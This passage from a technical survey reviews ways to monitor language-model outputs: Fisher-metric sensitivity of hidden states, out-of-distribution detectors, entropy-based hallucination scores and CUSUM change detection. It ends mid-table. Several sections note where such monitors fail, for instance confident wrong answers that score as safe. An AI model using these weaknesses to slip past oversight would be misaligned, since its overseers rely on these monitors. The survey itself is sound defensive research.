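RAINPROOF uses only the output probabilities. Anyone who runs the model can also use the Fisher metric to calculate how much those probabilities would change after a slight change to the hidden state, the vector from which the last layer computes the logits. Two research groups have used this sensitivity to detect unfamiliar inputs, both in image classifiers. Studies of language models have instead examined the geometry itself and how well it predicts the effect of deliberate changes.

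### Carrying the Fisher metric back to the hidden state

Let h be the hidden state. The last layer computes the logits as Wh + b, where the matrix W has one row wₜ for each token t. A small step δ in h changes the logit of token t by wₜ·δ. Softmax ignores any change that all the logits share, so to first order the log-probability of t changes by (wₜ − w̄)·δ, where w̄ = Σₜ pₜwₜ is the probability-weighted average of the rows. The squared Fisher length of the step is the expected square of that change:

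Σₜ pₜ((wₜ − w̄)·δ)² = δᵀGδ, where G = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) gives the short proof. G is called the pullback metric because it measures a step in h by the length of the resulting change in the next-token distribution. For nearby distributions, KL divergence is about half the squared Fisher length, so a step δ in h changes the output by a KL divergence of roughly ½δᵀGδ.

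With two tokens, G reduces to p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ, where p is the probability of either one. Only the component of a step along w₁ − w₂ affects the output. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is undecided (p = 0.5), 0.0099 when p = 0.99 and about 0.0001 when p = 0.9999.

A three-token example shows both effects. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), with b = 0. The hidden state h = (1.95, 0.69) then produces the toy distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and G has diagonal entries 0.21 and 0.16 and off-diagonal entries of −0.14.

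| Hidden state | Probabilities | Step | Predicted KL | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.95, 0.69) | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.00045 | 0.00044 |
| (1.95, 0.69) | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.00325 | 0.00315 |
| (9.73, 3.47) | 0.998, 0.0019, 0.00006 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.000038 | 0.000036 |

All three steps have the same length. From the original hidden state, (0.1, −0.1) has seven times the effect of (0.1, 0.1) because it moves probability between the two likeliest tokens, whereas (0.1, 0.1) raises the probability of both and lowers that of an unlikely token. In the last row, h has the same direction but is five times longer. The model now gives almost all the probability to one token, so the step has about 1/85 of its former effect.

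G is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, whether that answer is true or false, so a monitor cannot treat low sensitivity as evidence that the answer is correct.

A change to a hidden state in an earlier layer has to pass through the rest of the network to affect the output. *FishBack* (2026), which uses the Fisher metric to steer a model's output by editing its activations, writes the metric for that hidden state as JᵀHJ. H is the Fisher metric at the network's output, and J is the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the hidden state.

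At the last layer, G depends on h only through p, because W is fixed after training. Computing G therefore adds no information about the input if a monitor already has the full next-token distribution. However, G also uses W, which reflects how similar tokens are to each other. If the rows of W for "big" and "huge" are close together, splitting probability between them adds little to G, whereas it raises entropy as much as the same split between any other two words. This could partly make up for the fact that none of the divergences take meaning into account, although "big" and "small" may also have similar rows because they fit many of the same sentences.

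### Fisher–Rao Sensitivity

In 2022, Gomes and colleagues built IGEOOD, the forerunner of these detectors. It summarizes each class in a classifier's training data by a central distribution, then adds up the Fisher–Rao distances from the classifier's output on a new input to each central distribution. With access to the network's internals, it also models the features at each layer as Gaussian distributions and measures the Fisher–Rao distances between them.

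*Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) uses local sensitivity instead of distance. It found that a trained classifier's predictions are more sensitive on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. According to a third-party summary of the paper on Papernotes, the proposed explanation is that training settles the network's weights where small changes to them hardly affect predictions on the training data, but doesn't ensure the same stability on other data.

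Their score is the trace of a Fisher matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, which adds up the sensitivity over all directions. The directions here are changes to the last layer's weights W instead of changes to h. If the class is y, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to W is the product of h and the vector e_y − p, where e_y has a 1 for class y and 0 for the others. The squared length of that gradient is ‖h‖²‖e_y − p‖². Averaging over classes drawn from p gives

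trace = ‖h‖² (1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²)

The first factor is the magnitude of the features. The second measures output uncertainty and is zero when one class has all the probability. Researchers had already used both as signs of an unfamiliar input, and the formula derives them from a single quantity.

Multiplying the squared magnitude of h by the uncertainty can hide an unusual input, because a factor near zero can keep the score low even when the other factor is large. In the three-token example, the score for the original h is 4.27 × 0.46 = 1.96. Making h five times longer multiplies the squared magnitude by 25, but the uncertainty falls to 0.0039 and the score drops to 0.42. An input with unusually large features and a confident prediction would therefore look familiar.

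Nguyen and colleagues therefore switched to a sum of three terms: the output uncertainty, the size of the features within a subspace that separates the familiar classes well, and the size of the component outside that subspace. They weight the terms so that each varies equally on familiar data, so they need no anomalous examples. To justify the sum formally, they treat the terms as coordinates of a product manifold, a space on which squared lengths add. This is a modelling decision, since the Fisher matrix of the actual last layer gives the product rather than the sum.

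The experiments that Papernotes lists all used image data, and none involved a language model. The main ones treated ImageNet-1K photographs as familiar and tested two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on four other image collections. Others used the smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. The table gives AUROCs for ViT-B/16. ViM is an earlier detector that also adds a feature term to a logit term.

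| Detector | ImageNet-O | iNaturalist | Places365 | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace (product) | 0.890 | 0.969 | 0.863 | 0.886 |
| Additive score | 0.926 | 0.988 | 0.895 | 0.934 |
| IGEOOD | 0.917 | 0.979 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Energy | 0.917 | 0.979 | 0.891 | 0.906 |
| ViM | 0.923 | 0.989 | 0.908 | 0.933 |

The trace alone, which is the part that follows directly from information geometry, performed worse than IGEOOD and the much simpler energy score on all four collections. Restricting it to well-chosen subspaces while keeping the product helped, but it still performed worse than both. Only the sum was competitive, averaging 0.936 against ViM's 0.938. So the geometry is useful here mainly for explaining why existing detectors work.

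### A detector built on the hidden-state metric

FOLD, the detector introduced in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), scores images by the trace of G itself and treats a large trace as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. They call G the feature Hessian because it is also the matrix of second derivatives of the log of the softmax denominator with respect to h.

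A long h pushes the softmax towards certainty and G towards zero, so FOLD divides h by ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1, before computing the score. This acts like a temperature that adapts to each input. The right amount of correction depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, dividing by the full length (α = 1) raised the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.925. On ImageNet-200, a larger and more varied set of photographs, it cut the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.622, while a partial correction raised it to 0.887.

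Across four image benchmarks, FOLD averaged 0.872, against 0.862 for a nearest-neighbour detector. Park and colleagues also devised a way to choose α without anomalous examples, by deleting the correct class's logit for familiar inputs and using the results as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. With α chosen that way, FOLD averaged 0.862, the same as the nearest-neighbour detector.

They also tested how much W contributes. Computing the same kind of score in logit space leaves W out, and the trace there is 1 − Σᵢpᵢ², the uncertainty factor from before. This score averaged 0.861 over the four benchmarks. Carrying the metric back to the hidden state therefore raised the average by about 0.011, but it did not improve the result on CIFAR-10.

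It is doubtful that any of this would carry over to text. When an image classifier splits its probability between classes, the input is often unusual, but a language model often splits its probability between tokens in ordinary text. A raw sensitivity score would need some correction for this ordinary ambiguity, which neither image detector needed.

### What the metric does in language models

Picozzi studied the same metric in language models, where it is a much better guide to a model's behaviour than the raw activations are. One reason is that hidden coordinates are arbitrary. Multiply one coordinate of h by 10, divide the matching column of W by 10, and every output stays the same. Ordinary distances between hidden states change, while G adjusts so that the predicted KL does not. (The trace of G does change. In the three-token example, rescaling the first coordinate this way would cut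 it from 0.37 to 0.16, so detectors based on the trace give up some of the invariance that recommends the metric.)

Picozzi tested whether similar spelling or a simple word-sequence predictor could explain why models agree about which contexts have similar next-token distributions. He separately removed the part of the agreement that each could account for, and at least 98% remained each time. Converting every model's output into a distribution over the next byte of text, which made different vocabularies directly comparable, gave a rank correlation of 0.91.

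The geometry can also be recovered from prediction quality alone. Picozzi took the 32 most important output directions from a model with 6.9 billion parameters, then forced four smaller models from the same Pythia family to use directions progressively further from these. Their prediction loss on held-out text rose almost exactly in proportion to the squared distance between the two sets of directions. Picozzi also trained three types of network on pairs of artificial languages. Switching the language shifted the geometry by more than 99% of the intended squared amount, while switching the type of network barely moved it.

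The metric also predicts the side effects of interventions. Suppose we want to make a model prefer a true statement to a false one by adding a vector to its hidden state. Many vectors would change the preference by the same amount, and G can be used to find the one that disturbs the rest of the output least. Across 11 models, Picozzi predicted in advance how much more disturbance an ordinary gradient step would cause than the step chosen with G. The median ratio of measured to predicted values was 0.967 over 3,515 measurements. The prediction is a local approximation, so it is less accurate for larger interventions. The ratio averaged 0.918 for the smallest of three intervention sizes and 0.755 for the largest.

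A smaller experiment bears more directly on monitoring. Picozzi switched off individual features inside Pythia-410M 303 times and measured the effect on the next-token distribution. The effect predicted from G had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual KL, compared with 0.896 for the strength of the feature's activation. G is therefore a better guide than activation strength to which internal changes matter to the output.

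These results show that G measures how far the output moves, but they are not evidence that it detects anomalies, because a large movement may be harmless or even an improvement. The main experiments did not use a Fisher score to separate false answers from true ones or unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Picozzi suggests running a fixed set of prompts through successive versions of a model to audit how its geometry changes, but did not test this.

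### Hidden-state distances and their disputed direction

Other researchers look for hallucinations by measuring distances between hidden states directly, without the Fisher metric. Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev (2025), in *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, compared the hidden states of a prompt with those of the model's response. They worked with answers that were supposed to rely on a supplied document, and measured the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

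MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are hidden states from the prompt, y and y′ are hidden states from the response, and the kernel k measures how similar two vectors are. MMD is small when a prompt state and a response state are, on average, about as similar as two states from the same source.

Versions of the paper differ on what a large distance means. In the abstract of the first version, from June 2025, hallucinated responses lie closer to their prompts than well-supported ones do, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggested that correct answers take more reasoning, which moves the hidden states away from the prompt, while hallucinations come from "lazy" rephrasing. The score was therefore the negative of the distance. The later version treats greater distance as the sign of hallucination, so the "lazy" explanation no longer applies.

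The first version of the method trained a neural network to adjust the kernel, moving supported answers farther from their prompts and hallucinated ones closer. The later version relies on bootstrapping, which compares the measured distance with the distances that would arise by chance if prompt and response came from the same distribution. It also tests whether the detector can learn from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, instead of from labelled hallucinations.

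How the detector chooses its inputs may explain how both directions could look right. A language model has many attention heads, components that each produce a vector for every token, and the detector uses at most six of them. The first version ranked the heads by the AUROC of the negative distance on labelled examples and chose from the top. A head on which hallucinations lay further from the prompt would score below 0.5 and be excluded. The selection therefore kept heads on which hallucinations lay closer to the prompt, and ranking with the opposite sign would have selected different heads.

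Results in the later version support this reading. When Oblovatny and colleagues selected heads for Llama-2-13B using the NLI dataset SNLI, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.94 on answers to SQuAD questions. When they used MNLI, another NLI dataset, the AUROC was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.86 with SNLI and 0.41 with MNLI.

The high SQuAD figures are also unrepresentative. With heads selected on labelled hallucinations, the later detector scored 0.65 on Llama-2-13B's answers to MS MARCO questions and 0.55 on its news summaries, against 0.62 and 0.53 for a baseline that uses only the model's token entropies. (One table gives 0.94 for a further summary dataset, XSum, but that column appears to repeat the SQuAD results, and another table gives 0.60.)

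Scores that measure how widely hidden states spread out conflict in a similar way. *D-Score* (2026) counts the directions in which a text's hidden states are active and treats a high count as a sign of hallucination, on the theory that unsupported claims activate extra directions associated with conflict or uncertainty. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) averages the logarithms of the singular values, which measure how far the states spread along each direction, and treats a low average as a possible sign of hallucination. Both rules can hold, because a response's hidden states may spread weakly in many directions. As with RAINPROOF's distance from uniform, though, an operator would need labelled examples to know whether to flag high or low scores.

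## Detecting hallucinations from token entropies in a single pass

Hallucination detectors can use token entropies instead of hidden states. The three main methods in this section take one answer, compute the entropy of some or all of its next-token distributions, and treat high entropy as a warning that the answer may be wrong. They take little compute because they don't need a second answer or a second model. The usual baseline is semantic entropy, which generates about ten answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ.

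These methods don't require distances along a curved surface. Entropy is ln n minus the KL divergence from uniform, where n is the vocabulary size. A response's average entropy is therefore ln n minus RAINPROOF's uniform score at α = 1, so the two carry the same information with opposite signs.

### How semantic entropy works

Token entropy mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94 nats. But the first two mean the same thing, and combining them gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

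If the second answer were "Rome", there would be nothing to merge, so the entropy over meanings would stay at 0.94. The first next-token distribution has probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and therefore an entropy of 0.94, whether the second answer is another wording of "Paris" or another city.

Semantic entropy puts this merging into practice in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
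2. Use an entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, to compare the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other, given the question.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

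If the API returns no probabilities, a discrete version uses each group's share of the samples instead. Five answers of "Paris", four of "It's Paris" and one of "London" again give 0.33.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. They were looking for confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily between samples. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero.

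Across five question sets and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the ungrouped answers. Both methods use several samples, so the gap measures the benefit of grouping answers by meaning. A single-pass score was not part of this comparison.

The grouping also makes mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave the year 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The entailment model put them in different groups, so the method wrongly flagged a confabulation. Kuhn and colleagues checked an earlier entailment model against 300 hand-labelled generations and found it was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 95.5% accurate on CoQA (questions asked in conversation).

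### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, treat detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that a response's token entropies come from the same distribution as those of faithful answers. To estimate that distribution, a person or a judge model labels a set of calibration answers, and the method discards the hallucinated ones and pools every token entropy from the rest. F₀(z) is the share of pooled entropies that are no higher than z. If a new response has mean entropy h̄ and maximum entropy h_max, its Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) is

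CES = √( F₀(h̄) · F₀(h_max) )

The test rejects the null hypothesis, and so flags a hallucination, when CES exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the pool contains ten entropies: 0, 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.5. A response with entropies 0.05, 0.1, 1.6 and 0.05 has a mean of 0.45, which is at least as high as seven of the ten, and a maximum of 1.6, which is at least as high as nine. Its CES is √(0.7 × 0.9) = 0.79. A response with an entropy of 0.45 at all four steps has the same mean but a CES of 0.70. Including the maximum is meant to help detect a response that is confident except at one token, such as an invented date.

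The first of the method's two kinds of guarantee limits the error in the estimated reference distribution, F₀. With L faithful calibration answers, the chance that the estimate is wrong by ε or more anywhere is at most 2exp(−2Lε²), so 738 answers are enough for 95% confidence that the error is below 0.05. An error of 0.05 is still large relative to the median gap between the faithful and hallucinated distributions in the experiments, which was 0.10 when measured at the entropy where they differ most.

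The second guarantee concerns the alarms. If hallucinated answers have a higher mean entropy than faithful ones, both error rates fall exponentially with the number of tokens m. For a suitable threshold, the false-positive rate is at most

exp( −2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln n)² )

where μ₀ is the mean entropy of faithful tokens and μ is a higher value that sets the threshold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and μ half a nat above μ₀, the bound is 0.69 for 100 tokens and 0.02 for 1,000 tokens. So it promises very little for an ordinary short answer.

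Both guarantees assume that the token entropies in a faithful answer are independent draws from one distribution. Villani and colleagues measured the correlation between neighbouring entropies and found a median of 0.061, with 80.5% of sequences consistent with no correlation. But the answers were typically 4 to 15 tokens long, and in a ten-token answer, a correlation of up to about 0.6 would still count as consistent with none, so the evidence for independence is weak.

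### How CES compares with semantic entropy

Villani and colleagues tested CES on ten models and eight sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Six models were open-weight, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and four were OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o-mini). For each of the 80 combinations of model and question set, a judge model compared up to 500 responses with reference answers.

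The median AUROC was 0.653 for CES and 0.652 for plain mean entropy. CES beat mean entropy more often than chance would explain, but by very little. The table gives averages over the eight question sets for four of the models. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "yes" or an equivalent when asked whether its own answer is correct.

| Model | CES | Mean entropy | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
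|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

CES beat semantic entropy in 72% of the 80 comparisons, but the overall difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. CES used one generation, whereas semantic entropy used ten sampled answers and an entailment model. Semantic entropy was better in some settings, such as Llama-2-13B's answers to CoQA, where it scored 0.76 and CES scored 0.67.

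However, semantic entropy did much worse here than the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. They had withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions to make models confabulate. In the later experiments, some models hallucinated on only 4% of the questions in some sets, which leaves about 20 wrong answers to detect. The entailment models also differed. On GPT-4o-mini, the discrete version of semantic entropy averaged 0.62 and the standard version 0.58, although Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally. The semantic entropy baseline may therefore have been too weak, so the result is better evidence that CES matches mean entropy than that it matches semantic entropy at its best. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, also uses a different entailment model from some earlier versions of semantic entropy, so detectors called "semantic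 entropy" can group answers differently.

The paper's title refers to its claim that the shape of the entropy distribution, and not only its mean, reveals hallucination. Faithful and hallucinated tokens had significantly different entropy distributions in 72 of the 80 combinations, and in all 80 after Villani and colleagues subtracted each group's mean. This increase is odd, because removing a difference should make the groups harder to tell apart. It probably occurred because many token entropies are close to zero in both groups, and subtracting two different means moves those two clusters apart. The small gain over mean entropy better indicates how much the shape helps.

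### What calibration corrects

An entropy of 0.4 nats may be ordinary for one model and unusual for another. F₀ converts an entropy into its percentile among faithful tokens, which puts different models and tasks on the same scale from 0 to 1.

This conversion hardly affects AUROC. F₀ never decreases, so on its own it cannot reverse the order of two mean entropies or two maximum entropies. It affects only the relative weight of the mean and the maximum when CES multiplies them. When Villani and colleagues replaced half of the calibration pool with hallucinated tokens, the median AUROC stayed at 0.653. They present this as robustness, and it does mean an operator can build the reference without labels. But a contaminated reference changes what a given threshold means, and AUROC does not measure that change.

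CES is also not a p-value, because F₀ describes the entropy of single tokens, while h_max is the highest entropy among all the tokens in an answer. If the m tokens in a faithful answer are independent, the expected value of F₀(h_max) is about m/(m + 1), which is 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.998 for 500. A long faithful answer will therefore tend to score higher than a short one with the same mean entropy. Villani and colleagues describe CES as comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold, but they built a separate reference for each of the 80 combinations, using the same responses they then scored. The AUROCs do not test whether one threshold would work for all 80 combinations, or for new answers.

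### Learning from a few logprobs

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for APIs that return only a few logprobs per token. Its Entropy Production Rate (EPR) is the mean token entropy, computed from the K most likely tokens at each step. In 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001, so this truncation usually leaves out very little probability.

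The learned version, WEPR, gives each rank its own weight. Let sₖⱼ = −pₖⱼ log₂ pₖⱼ be the contribution of the k-th most likely token at step j to the entropy, here in bits. Then

WEPR = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ · (mean of sₖⱼ over j) + Σₖ γₖ · (maximum of sₖⱼ over j)

Logistic regression sets the weights β and γ from answers that a judge model has labelled as correct or incorrect. With K = 15, there are 31 weights to learn. Like CES, WEPR combines an average with a maximum, but it can also learn that doubt among the lower-ranked tokens matters more than doubt between the top two. (The training labels mark correct answers as 1, yet the paper describes the resulting token score as a risk of hallucination, so anyone reusing the method should check the sign.)

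Moslonka and colleagues ran their experiments on four open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. They trained WEPR on TriviaQA and tested it on held-out TriviaQA questions and on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. They also wrote 50 questions about one company's annual report and tried to detect which answers the model produced without seeing the relevant page. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with ten further samples, and HalluDetect is another detector trained on token probabilities.

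| Detector | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Missing page |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| WEPR | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| HalluDetect | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

EPR and WEPR take about 80 microseconds per answer, while SelfCheckGPT takes at least 10 seconds. The two single-pass scores also did better on average. Semantic entropy was not among the baselines, so the results don't show whether grouping the samples by meaning would have matched their performance.

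Performance on TriviaQA stopped improving at about 8 to 10 logprobs per token, so APIs that return 20 should provide enough. The five that Fireworks and Azure returned to Chauvin and colleagues may be too few to reach the best performance.

### The first token of the answer

A still simpler method looks at a single token. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, reason that a model answering "Who wrote Hamlet?" usually commits itself at the first word of the name. Their detector skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", takes the 100 most likely tokens at the next position, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With H for the entropy of the result and K = 100, first-token confidence is

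φ = 1 − H / ln K

φ is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution over the K = 100 tokens, divided by its maximum value. It is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. A first-token distribution of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives φ = 0.80, and one of 0.99 and 0.01 gives φ = 0.99.

Gabriel and Wang tested three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA. Their main baseline was semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the model's main answer.

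| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall | Generations per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 | 1 |
| Semantic agreement | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 | 11 |
| Exact-wording agreement | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 | 11 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 1 |

First-token confidence was significantly better than semantic agreement for three of the six combinations of model and question set. Gabriel and Wang reasonably conclude that it matches semantic agreement, which takes more computation.

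Semantic agreement is a cruder measure than semantic entropy. If five of ten answers agree with the main one, agreement is 0.5 whether the other five are the same as each other or all different. Semantic entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. The experiment therefore does not directly compare first-token confidence with semantic entropy.

The third row of the table may explain why one token is enough. Grouping answers only when their wording was identical did almost as well as grouping them by meaning, so these short answers rarely expressed the same meaning in different words. Semantic entropy was designed to handle such differences, which would be more common if the model answered in full sentences. The answer "It's Paris", for example, begins with a token that has nothing to do with the choice of city, and the detector does not skip that token.

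The two kinds of score overlap a good deal but not completely. Combining first-token confidence with semantic agreement raised AUROC by 0.021 on average, and by 0.045 for Mistral on TriviaQA. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) also combines the two, because repeated samples are little help when they all contain the same error, while token probabilities may still indicate some uncertainty. Wrong answers given with consistently high confidence remain hard to detect even with both scores.

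### When temperature, task or model changes

Temperature can affect an entropy score by rescaling the probabilities and by changing which tokens the model generates. Rescaling changes the entropy of the toy distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) from 0.80 nats at temperature 1 to 0.35 at temperature 0.5 or 1.02 at temperature 2. An operator who computes entropy after the rescaling would need a new threshold every time the temperature changed.

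The first effect disappears if the API returns logprobs at temperature 1. Moslonka and colleagues report that OpenAI's API and vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, both do this. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature for Falcon-3-10B from 1.0 to 0.6, AUROC changed by less than 0.01.

Semantic entropy depends on temperature in a more basic way, because at temperature zero every sample would be the same and the score would always be zero. Too high a temperature produces varied answers even to questions that the model can answer reliably. Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature could make a significant difference, while Farquhar and colleagues found their version fairly insensitive to the details of sampling. Gabriel and Wang sampled at 0.7 without tuning the temperature, which may have slightly disadvantaged semantic agreement.

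Changing the task had a larger effect, lowering WEPR's average AUROC from 0.84 on TriviaQA to 0.69 on WebQuestions. This was mainly because WebQuestions was harder for entropy scores, not because of the learned weights, since EPR has no learned weights and also fell, from 0.77 to 0.65. The weights did help less on WebQuestions, where WEPR's lead over EPR shrank from 0.07 to 0.04.

Changing the model can improve or worsen results. On questions people had typed into Google, CES had a median AUROC of 0.56 for the open-weight models and 0.68 for the OpenAI models. On arithmetic word problems, it scored 0.73 for the open-weight models and 0.67 for the OpenAI models. A validation result for one model and task therefore poorly predicts the result for another, even with the same formula.

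Detectors' scores also depend on how a wrong answer is defined. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that detectors scored much lower when a judge model assessed factual accuracy than when answers were graded by the common method of counting overlapping words. It also found that answer length alone could match some complex detectors. The three single-pass papers all used judge models, which reduces the problem with word overlap. In the experiments by Villani and colleagues, length had a median AUROC of 0.562, well below the 0.653 of CES, so CES was not just measuring length.

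### Long answers

The mean token entropy becomes less sensitive to a single uncertain token as the answer gets longer. If all other entropies are near zero, one token with an entropy of 2 nats raises the mean by 0.2 nats in a ten-token answer, but by only 0.004 nats in a 500-token answer. Length does not dilute the maximum entropy, but a long faithful answer will probably contain a high-entropy token, perhaps at the start of a sentence, so the maximum could wrongly flag that answer as a hallucination.

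Summing the negative log-probabilities of an answer's tokens has a different drawback. The total grows with every token, so a long correct answer can get a higher uncertainty score than a short wrong one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) uses this sum to score a single answer, which the model generates by choosing the most likely token at each step. The score outperformed methods that use several samples and need more computation. According to the paper, dividing the sum by length can make the score less accurate.

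Villani and colleagues tested CES on lengths of up to 5,000 tokens, but with artificial sequences made by drawing entropies at random from pools of faithful and hallucinated tokens. The error rates were about 30–40% at around 10 tokens and below 0.1% at 1,000. Every token of a hallucinated answer came from the hallucinated pool, whereas a real 1,000-token answer may contain one false sentence among many true ones. Villani and colleagues list long answers as an open problem.

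Semantic entropy also performs poorly on long answers if it compares them whole. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where models could write up to 256 tokens of working, it scored 0.47 for GPT-4.1, slightly worse than guessing, while CES scored 0.77. For Llama-3-8B, the scores were 0.53 and 0.69. This is probably because two correct solutions can set out their steps differently, and the entailment model classifies them as different answers.

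Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by splitting long answers into individual claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They scored each claim by averaging the semantic entropy over its questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true. It also takes a lot of computation, because each biography has about seven claims and even one question per claim would require 21 extra answers.

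That comparison included no single-pass score because GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time. Single-pass methods therefore do not yet have a tested procedure for long factual text, as semantic entropy does, but we can't tell from these experiments how far behind they would have been.

The closest equivalent in a single pass is WEPR's score for individual tokens, which uses the β weights and leaves out the maximum over the whole answer. Annotators judged these token scores acceptable in 78.1% of 334 test samples. The scores are available while the model is still writing, but a high score on one token may only reflect a choice between phrasings. Moslonka and colleagues found such false alarms most often at the beginning of an answer, where an early warning would be most useful.

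## How quickly a monitor can notice that a hallucination has begun

The entropy scores in the previous section apply to finished answers. A monitor meant to interrupt the model has to decide after every token whether a hallucination has begun, and its usefulness depends on how much more the model writes before the alarm. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) presents a detector that scores every word of an answer. In companion work, Itkin used change-detection theory to measure how quickly a version that reads only forward could react.

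### Run length and delay

In the standard setting, observations arrive one at a time. They follow one distribution, f₀, before an unknown change point and another, f₁, from then on. For a hallucination, the change point is the onset, the first token of the false or unsupported passage.

The average run length to a false alarm, γ, is the mean number of tokens before the detector raises an alarm on text that contains no hallucination. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per token, so γ = 100 means a rate of 1%. The expected detection delay is the mean number of tokens from the start of a hallucination to the alarm.

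Lowering the threshold shortens both the detection delay and the time until a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the mean of some noisy data rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a shift too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the detector raises the alarm 60 observations after the shift. A threshold of 1 would detect the shift sooner, but it causes a false alarm at observation 112.

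### The CUSUM recursion

The detector in that example is CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running sum W, starting at zero, and updates it with each observation Xₜ:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln( f₁(Xₜ) / f₀(Xₜ) ))

The alarm goes off when Wₜ reaches a threshold b. The log ratio is positive when the observation is more typical of hallucinated text than of faithful text. Its mean is negative before the onset and positive afterwards, when it equals the KL divergence of f₁ from f₀. Without the reset at zero, a long faithful passage would push the sum far below zero, and a later hallucination would have to make up that deficit before the alarm could go off.

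Suppose a monitor records only whether each token's entropy is high, which is the case for 10% of faithful tokens and 40% of hallucinated ones. A high-entropy token adds ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.4 to the sum, and any other token subtracts ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.4. The threshold is 2, and the hallucination begins at token 7.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
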